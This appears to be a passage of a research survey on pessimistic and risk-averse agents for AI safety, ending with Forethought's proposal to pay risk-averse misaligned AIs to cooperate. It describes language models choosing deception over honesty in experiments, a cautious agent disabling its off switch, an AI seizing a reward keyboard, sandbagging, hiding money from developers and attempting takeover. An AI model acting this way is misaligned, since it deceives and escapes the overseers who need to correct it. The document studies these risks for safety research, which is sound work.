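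The team also tested DR-FREE on a simulated four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. The robot failed, for example by falling too low, in 6% of episodes with δ = 0, 20% with MaxDiff and 23% with another planning method, but never with DR-FREE. Each method had only 30 runs, so 6% is about two failures, and a difference that small from zero could easily be luck. The difference in reward is stronger evidence, since DR-FREE's average was more than one standard deviation above every other method's.

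The weakest part of the system is the radius, which the designers set by hand. For the rovers, they used the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the target distribution, KL(q‖P⁰), capped at 100 nats. This measures how far the rover is from its goal, not how wrong its model might be. If the learned model reproduced the bias exactly and had the right amount of noise, its error 1 m from the centre along the arena's length would be about 5 nats, whereas an error of 100 nats would be obvious from a single observation.

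This choice also means that the radius affects the rover's path. Once a ball is large enough to contain the worst outcome, enlarging it can't raise the expected cost, but the worst-case total also includes δ, which keeps growing. The agent then prefers whichever action has the smallest δ, and in this experiment δ was smallest near the goal. With a 50% larger radius, the rover headed straight for the goal and crashed into an obstacle.

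## Can an agent that assumes the worst model be safe in a world it has not modelled?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, argue that nobody can list all the disasters to forbid in a complex environment. They look instead for an agent that is wary of anything new. Pessimism over models is a natural way to build one. The agent considers several models that fit its evidence and values each action by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. It therefore takes a gamble only if the gamble looks good under all of them.

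A KL ball or KL penalty makes an agent pessimistic about errors in the reference model's probabilities, but not about outcomes that the model leaves out.

### Outcomes the reference model leaves out

Suppose the agent has two models of the running gamble. Under the first, the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The second adds a 1% chance of a disaster with utility −100 and splits the other 99% as before. If the agent uses only the first model as Q, no adversary with a finite δ or a positive θ can choose a P that allows the disaster, so the gamble's value never falls below 0. Even the most cautious agent of this kind would therefore prefer the gamble to a sure −1, although the gamble might end in disaster.

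The agent could instead give the second model a small weight and average the two to get Q. The next table shows the effect on the gamble's value.

| Weight on the second model | Probability of disaster under Q | Expected utility | Value with θ = 10 | Value with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 8.41 | 8.55 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 9.00 | 7.92 | 8.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 9.00 | 4.29 | 8.53 |
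| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 8.99 | −9.68 | 8.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 8.89 | −31.12 | 8.02 |

With θ = 10, the agent takes a sure 8 instead of gambling even when the weight is only 0.01%, but with δ = 0.01 it still gambles when the weight is 10%. As with the rare disasters discussed earlier, its caution also depends on how bad the designer says the disaster is.

The added probability must also differ between actions. If the sure 8 carries the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster as the gamble, it is worth −9.75 at θ = 10, less than the gamble's −9.68, so the agent gambles, just as it did when its model contained no disaster. Adding the same small probability of disaster to every action makes their values very low but doesn't change the choice. To change the choice, the designer needs some idea of which actions are dangerous.

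The way relative entropy treats zero probabilities is useful when the distribution describes the agent's own actions. Developers of language models often penalise a model for moving away from a trusted base policy during reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a bad outcome that is impossible under the base policy is also impossible under any policy at a finite relative entropy from it. A limit on total variation doesn't give this protection. When the distribution is a world model instead, the same property keeps the agent from considering bad events that the model gives zero probability.

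### The worst of the most probable world-models

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the models by Bayes' rule and ranks the models by weight.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds a fixed coverage level, such as 95%.
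3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.
4. It either follows that policy for one step or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action.

(Their symbol for the coverage level is β, which has nothing to do with inverse temperature.)

In the two-model example, suppose the second model has a weight of 1%. At 95% coverage the agent considers only the first model, values the gamble at 9 and takes it. At 99.5% coverage it considers both, values the gamble at 7.91 and takes the sure 8. A model's weight determines only whether the agent considers it, so a barely plausible model, once included, counts as much as a likely one.

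To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Take the true world-model and construct a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. While E has not happened, no evidence can favour the true model over its twin. If the twin is among the models the agent considers, any policy that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then do something else or defer to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first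 time is at most

(1 − coverage) / (prior weight of the twin).

For example, if the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires coverage of 99.999999%. The required coverage is lower if the mentor first acts alone for a while, because the evidence then raises the weights of the true model and its twin together.

This guarantee covers disasters that no designer has described, which a KL ball can't do. Once the mentor has caused E and the reward has continued, the evidence rules out the twin and the agent can cause E too. Cohen and Hutter summarise this as "pessimists respect precedent". The agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it is equally reluctant to be the first to try something beneficial.

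The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The set of world-models must contain the true one. It must also contain the twins, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. Checking whether E has happened must also fit within those limits. No practical computer could do the calculation for a set this rich, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

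They also explain why robust Markov decision processes don't solve the problem. Those methods assume that the agent approximately knows every transition probability. To learn them all, it would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

The assumption that one of the agent's models is true may be impossible to meet. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, argues that the real world contains the agent and may contain more complex agents, so no model simple enough for the agent to use describes it exactly. The agent might still learn some properties of the world, for example that every second digit in a sequence is zero. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of models that share a property. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case in the set, and if the true world has the property, the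 agent does at least as well as that worst case.

Taking the worst case over a set can make an agent abandon its own plans, as happened earlier with a KL budget that covered several decisions. In Diffractor's example, an agent sees how a fair coin lands and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in.

| Environment | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
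| COPY | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever way the coin lands. This averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Matching the coin averages 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

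The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding what each answer earns now, weighted by the 50% chance of heads, gives "tails" a worst case of 0.5 and "heads" a worst case of 0.25. The agent keeps to its plan. Each member of the set is thus a probability distribution with a scale and an offset, and its value for a policy is

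scale × expected reward + offset.

When the agent makes an observation, it removes the branches that the observation rules out and moves their expected reward into the offset. If the set has only one member, this reduces to Bayes' rule. The update keeps the agent consistent, but its choice then depends on what it would have earned in events that never occurred, which was also true of Hansen and Sargent's agent when it carried its unused budget forward.

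Most work on these agents is theoretical. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), for example, gives upper and lower bounds on regret for bandits with uncertain probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They began with ordinary two-armed bandits and a set with one member, and the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

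In a second bandit, the agent knew only that the first arm's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these chances could change at every step. It always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. The comparison agents were Bayesians, each certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range. This is a weak test because, as Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

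The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with $10 only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1, untouched. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. (The reported regrets imply a 1% chance and 100 pulls per run.) The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the two kinds of world and assumed the worse one, while the Bayesian agents had a prior. The results below are for agents that always took the action with the highest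 value.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior hardly improved when it used Thompson sampling, which means acting on a model drawn at random from its beliefs, and its catastrophe rate was 64.5%.

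In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled it 99 times. The agent learned which arm had the higher average reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm is the one with the trap.

All of these agents' hypotheses included the possibility of a trap. The experiment therefore shows the value of not having to guess how likely a known danger is, but it doesn't test how an agent copes with a danger missing from its hypotheses. The implementation also covers only problems without states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues say that work to extend it to multi-step decisions is partly under way. Their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

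### Pessimism that evidence cannot change

The agents described so far become less pessimistic as evidence rules out bad models. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with a wrong model may be safe only if some of its pessimism is permanent.

Their agent chooses between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches the agent. Deception has the higher expected utility if the agent believes that its chance of being caught is below

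(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45.

The agent can only hold beliefs within a fixed interval. When it tries deception, its belief settles on the point in the interval closest to the true chance. If the true chance is above 0.45, there are three cases:

- **Overconfident:** The whole interval is below 0.45. The agent deceives forever, because even its most pessimistic permitted belief favours deception.
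- **Conflicted:** The interval includes values on both sides of 0.45. Honesty can be stable, but an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk of deception, so it can also become optimistic again and return to deceiving.
- **Structurally pessimistic:** The whole interval is above 0.45. The agent stays honest whatever it observes.

The pessimistic agent would stay honest even if nobody ever caught a deceiver, because it can't learn that deception would benefit it if it can't represent that possibility. This uses the zero-probability limit as a safeguard.

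Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on models from six language-model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. System prompts gave each model a belief about the risk of being caught, such as 0 to 10% for the overconfident agent and 90 to 100% for the pessimistic one. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the model saw the results of its last ten. The overconfident agents deceived almost every time, even when the actual risk approached 100%, while the pessimistic agents almost never did, even when it was zero. The conflicted agents deceived less often as the risk rose but often failed to stop when it exceeded 45%.

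The pattern fits the theory, but the prompts may have worked as instructions rather than as limits on what the models could believe. A model told that deception is nearly always safe may keep deceiving after repeated failures because it is following its prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest building such limits into a system by adding a separate risk-assessment module whose estimates can't fall below a set level, choosing training data that includes more failures, or removing the parts of a network that represent optimistic beliefs. They haven't tested these methods.

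The designer also has to know which action is dangerous and how much the agent could gain from it. If successful deception were worth 2,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to about 0.95, so an agent that believes the risk is between 90% and 100% would no longer be structurally pessimistic. The argument therefore supports fixed pessimism about a known temptation, but this pessimism doesn't protect against one the designer hasn't thought of.

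### If the reference is itself learned

An agent can be close to a learned reference but far from what the reference is supposed to represent. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 1%. The relative entropy of the person's behaviour from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero relative entropy from the model but infinite relative entropy from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a gap can arise however close both the agent and the person are to the model.

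They also argue that a more careful imitator can make the problem worse. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good Bayesian imitator still assigns some probability to the person it imitates doing something simple but unusual. A reward-seeking agent can wait for such a situation and then switch to a simple policy with near-maximal reward. The relative entropy this requires has an upper bound that depends on how much code is needed to describe the event, the reward and one further quantity, but not on the amount of training data. More data help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

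Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a student's replies. The agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats from the original model over a whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and the sentiment classifier scored silence as neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. Silence is not a catastrophic outcome, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of their theory, but it shows that an agent's behaviour can change completely within a limit that looks strict.

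The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator uses 0.2 and 0.3. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given relative entropy of this imitator is also within that relative entropy of the person. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model.

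### When the agent refuses to act

The probabilities in the last example add up to only 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.5, the imitator asks for help instead of acting. If its plausible models disagree enough, every action gets probability zero, and it can do nothing on its own. Breakdown in linear control is a similar failure, in which every action is infinitely bad.

The objection is that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may be useless. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In reply, they show that their own agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5,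 and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

These results hold only in the limit and do not bound how long the agent will need help. For the pessimistic imitator, Cohen and colleagues cite a slightly stronger result: if the probability that it asks for help at each step is cubed, the sum over all time is finite. An agent without a mentor has neither protection against paralysis.

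### Wrong rewards and the incentive to take control

In a KL-robust agent, the adversary changes the probabilities of events but not the utility function. If the designer wrote the wrong utility function, the agent cautiously pursues the wrong goal. Cohen and colleagues consider such errors normal, because a reward rarely captures everything its designers care about. They describe a capable agent that could get the highest reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward signal.

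Caution can strengthen this incentive. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent can be almost certain of maximal long-term reward only if it controls the threats to itself, including threats from people. Suppose an agent earns 10 if its operators leave it running and 0 if they switch it off, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that they will. If it disables the switch, at some cost, it gets a sure 8. A risk-neutral agent leaves the switch alone, because 9 is more than 8. At λ = 0.5, leaving the switch alone is worth only 4.49, so the cautious agent disables it. (Risk aversion over resources raises related questions about what such an agent would do.)

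Cohen and Hutter's agent has a partial defence, because its world-models also predict rewards and so can differ on what the reward measures. In one model, the reward might be whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard, and in another, how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would use the second to value seizing the keyboard, since that model predicts unhappy operators and therefore a low reward.

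The result about unprecedented events supports the same conclusion. If no one has ever disabled the switch, and the agent considers the twin model in which doing so ends all reward, then disabling it has no value as a means to reward. Cohen and Hutter present the keyboard argument only as informal motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter. The argument also depends on which models the agent considers. If every model with enough weight identifies the reward with the number typed on the keyboard, assuming the worst gives the agent no reason to leave the keyboard alone.

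## Would exponential risk aversion make misaligned AI systems less dangerous?

The cautious agent in the last example disabled its off switch because taking control was its safe option. But an AI system that might fail to seize power would be gambling if it tried. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, therefore recommends training AI systems towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) in resources such as money and computing power. Developers would still try to give their systems good goals. Risk aversion would be a failsafe for systems that turn out misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

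### The argument for paying a cautious AI

A misaligned AI that gets nothing for cooperating has little to lose by rebelling, even if it will probably fail. Developers could therefore pay it and let it spend the money on its own goals after some vetting. It would lose this income if it rebelled and failed.

If an AI's utility is proportional to its resources, developers can't realistically offer it enough to make it cooperate. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if it were promised more than half the universe. If it were only 51% sure that the developers would keep their promise, they would have to promise it 98%.

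Forethought applies the usual CARA utility function, 1 − exp(−λw), to the AI's wealth w in dollars, including the present value of future payments (Forethought writes α for λ). This utility can't exceed 1, and at λ = 0.01, $400 has a utility of 0.98. When the prizes are larger than a few hundred dollars, the AI therefore cares almost entirely about how likely it is to get one, so it prefers a likely payment to a less likely takeover.

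### How large must the payment be?

Let q be the AI's probability of a successful takeover and p its probability that the developers will pay if it cooperates. Suppose that failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, and that the prize for takeover is so large that its utility is 1. The AI cooperates for a payment of x dollars if

p(1 − exp(−λx)) > q, which gives x > (1/λ) log [p/(p − q)].

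With λ = 0.01, q = 0.5 and p = 0.51, the threshold is 100 log 51, or $393.18. Forethought gives it as about $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, the threshold is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The next table gives the threshold for other beliefs and for a much smaller λ.

| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 | $118,000 |
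| 90% | 50% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 | $4.71 million |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

The payment is inversely proportional to λ. Forethought considers even $3.94 million affordable, since it comes to about $1,000 a day and a day of superintelligent labour would be worth far more. A wide range of λ would therefore be acceptable, but small bets can't show whether training has produced a value in that range. At λ = 0.000001, the AI is indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so a test at these stakes would have to detect a 50-cent difference in expected value to distinguish it from a risk-neutral AI.

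Forethought recommends paying tens to thousands of times the minimum, in case developers misjudge the AI's beliefs or risk aversion. It also recommends paying each running copy separately, because copies may not care about each other's income.

### Small thefts and savings

A very risk-averse AI has less incentive to attempt takeover but more incentive to commit small crimes that are likely to succeed. Forethought compares a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. The AI cooperates when its risk-aversion coefficient λ is 0.01, but steals when λ is above about 0.072.

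Even at λ = 0.01, the AI would steal if it could get more than about $70 with the same 99% chance. Making the promise more believable would raise that threshold, to about $283 if the AI were 95% sure of getting its $394.

The AI would also go to great lengths to protect what it already has. Suppose it has saved $2,000 and sees a 1% chance that someone will confiscate everything. It would then value its savings at only 100 log 100, or $461, so it would give up more than $1,500 to remove the risk. It might buy insurance, but it might also hide the money from its developers. Generous payments leave the AI with more to spend on such protection.

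### Would the AI distrust the promised payment?

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, this AI values every option as if an adversary could make bad outcomes more probable, subject to a penalty of 1/λ, here $100, per nat of KL divergence. The adversary would also distort the chance of payment. The following calculation is an inference from the formula, and Forethought's argument doesn't depend on it.

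The adversary makes the rebellion certain to fail, which takes log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth $69.31 to the AI. If the AI cooperates, the adversary lowers the chance that the promised $394 is paid from 51% to 2%, and cooperation is worth $69.33. So the AI distrusts the promise, but it distrusts its own chances of takeover slightly more. The $394 already accounts for this distrust, so developers don't have to promise more because of it.

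The deal is less secure if the AI's extra doubts are only about the promise. It may know its own abilities well but have little evidence about its developers' honesty. A 51% chance of payment is only 0.0002 nats of model error away from a 50% chance, at which no payment is enough. A 90% chance is 0.51 nats away, which leaves a much larger margin. A developer would gain far more by making the promise credible than by raising the offer.

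### Fear of catastrophe

Exponential utility has no lower limit. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with λ = 0.01 per paperclip. It turns down a gamble that would almost certainly produce blue paperclips, no matter how many, if the gamble also carries a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

Such an AI might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought replies that the AI can use its pay to soften a catastrophe, and cares almost as much about that as about preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling lowers the chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but that includes a 10.2% chance that the AI has been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips. This is just enough to make it cooperate.

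The reply works only if money is useful during the catastrophe. Forethought also acknowledges that if an instruction multiplies a tiny risk of catastrophe by 1,000, the AI obeys only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it could receive and spend its pay in that catastrophe. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and prefers to combine it with following instructions within fixed constraints.

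### When takeover is almost certain to succeed

No payment is enough once the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed at takeover than to be paid. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful systems and relies on the weaker ones that come before them, including the same system earlier in its training. These weaker systems may suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals, find security flaws and help align their successors.

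A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk aversion would remove "warning shots", failed early rebellions that might alert people to the danger, because a risk-averse AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could give compelling evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage. A failed takeover might still persuade governments more than a paid confession would, but waiting for one is dangerous because an AI that attempts takeover must have some chance of success. The more serious worry is that a very cautious AI might also avoid deals because it sees admitting misalignment as risky. Developers would then get neither kind of evidence.

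### Can a risk-averse AI be useful?

Much valuable work is risky, and a company wouldn't want its AI to avoid all of it. Forethought answers that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge funds already face this problem with human traders, and design bonuses to make them less cautious with the fund's money.

For example, suppose a project can score 0, 50 or 100, and the developers pay the AI nothing, $60 or $230 respectively. At λ = 0.01 these payments have utilities of 0, 0.45 and 0.90. The AI is then indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, so it is risk-neutral about the project.

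Payment could also discourage sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Suppose completing a safety task would lower a misaligned AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would do the task properly only if paid almost 2% of the universe, whereas Forethought's example AI would do it for $1.99.

This works only if someone can tell good work from bad, which is hard in alignment research. Forethought suggests auditing samples, having another AI criticise the work, or paying later, when people can judge it better. A five-year delay raises the $394 to about $633. The AI must also think that payment for good work is more likely than either a successful takeover or payment for bad work. If it expects bad work to pass inspection 70% of the time, no reward for good work is large enough unless the AI is more than 70% sure of getting it. The scheme makes reliable checking less necessary,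 but some is still needed.

### Why would the AI believe the promise?

An AI may doubt that an offer is real, because its developers control almost everything it sees, and they and their users will probably make fake offers in tests. It may also doubt that anyone will honour an old promise after advanced AI has transformed society. Forethought's main remedy is to actually pay AIs, in both training and deployment, to build a record of honouring offers. Companies could also reserve one communication channel for genuine offers, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. Offers of small payments are easier to believe, because developers can clearly afford them.

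The AI's focus on credibility also protects it against bribes. If it is 51% sure its developers would pay it $394 and at most 50% sure an outsider would pay, the outsider can't win it over with any amount. But if it were 60% sure the outsider would pay, an offer of about $180 would be enough. Forethought expects developers to win this contest because they can watch the AI more closely and because any outside offer might be one of their tests.

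### Would the AI reason its way out?

Forethought argues that a reflective AI would have no reason to abandon CARA preferences, even though they seem unwise when they lead it to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. It also values independent gambles separately, so expecting to repeat a gamble doesn't change its choice. Agents with many other kinds of risk aversion might decide to act risk-neutrally if they expect many repetitions or have many copies facing the same choice.

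These arguments show that the preferences are consistent, but an AI could have other reasons to change them. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and each dollar buys one paperclip. Being risk-averse about dollars would then get it fewer paperclips on average. Forethought conjectures that training would prevent this conflict by changing the AI's goal, since an AI that was irrational or wrong about what money buys would do badly elsewhere in training. The proposal depends heavily on this conjecture, because an AI could instead learn to give risk-averse answers while keeping its original goal.

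### Training for risk aversion

Forethought's simpler methods include describing the AI as risk-averse in its training documents and rewarding risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. A more ambitious method pays the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving out discounting, the payment for a reward r is

(1/λ) log [1 / (1 − k r exp(λA))],

where A is what the AI has already earned and k sets the scale. With λ = 0.01 and k = 0.1, the first point of reward earns $10.54 and the ninth earns $69.31. Each point adds exactly 0.1 to the AI's utility, so the behaviour that earns the most reward on average also has the highest expected utility. (Rewards need a cap, because the formula fails at the tenth point.) This guarantees that the two aims never conflict in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI comes to care about the money. An AI that cared only about reward would behave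 in the same way.

Forethought is optimistic mainly because it considers risk aversion an easy training target. Trainers can calculate the right choice between two gambles exactly, whereas they often can't tell whether an AI has followed a complex instruction. A misaligned goal is also tolerable as long as the AI is risk-averse about pursuing it. And AIs may learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they can fake it. In an earlier experiment, 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

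The hardest step is for risk aversion learned on small bets to generalize to a chance at world domination, which nobody can safely offer in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, built the RiskAverseOOD benchmark to study this step. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The table shows how often it chose the safe "Cooperate" option at astronomical stakes.

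| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the network's internal activity) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | About 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some questions where the best options are tied) | About 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They conclude that risk aversion doesn't yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. The best methods still failed to produce cooperation about 30% of the time, and a single wrong choice could cause a catastrophe.

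A model may also score well at large stakes without having learned any particular λ. One benchmark question offers a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and either gamble loses $70,000 if it fails. At λ = 0.01 the loss outweighs everything else, so a model can answer correctly by picking the gamble less likely to fail.

Dhoot, Pandey, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tried a broader approach in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with λ = 0.01, including statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if they were always given such a description. When the test questions took a different form, such as a decision inside a longer document, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of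 cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better.

The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which was the largest and most consistent unintended change Dhoot and colleagues found. If this shift carried over to real payments, it would make deferred pay for alignment research less effective.

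Without such training, most of the newest models are close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. GPT-4.1 valued this at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which their method counts as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, though its answers varied more with the wording, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. More capable models therefore don't have to be risk-neutral, but developers who want a particular degree of risk aversion will probably have to train for it. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. The RiskAverseOOD results have the same limitation, since no model in those tests had a real opportunity to take over.
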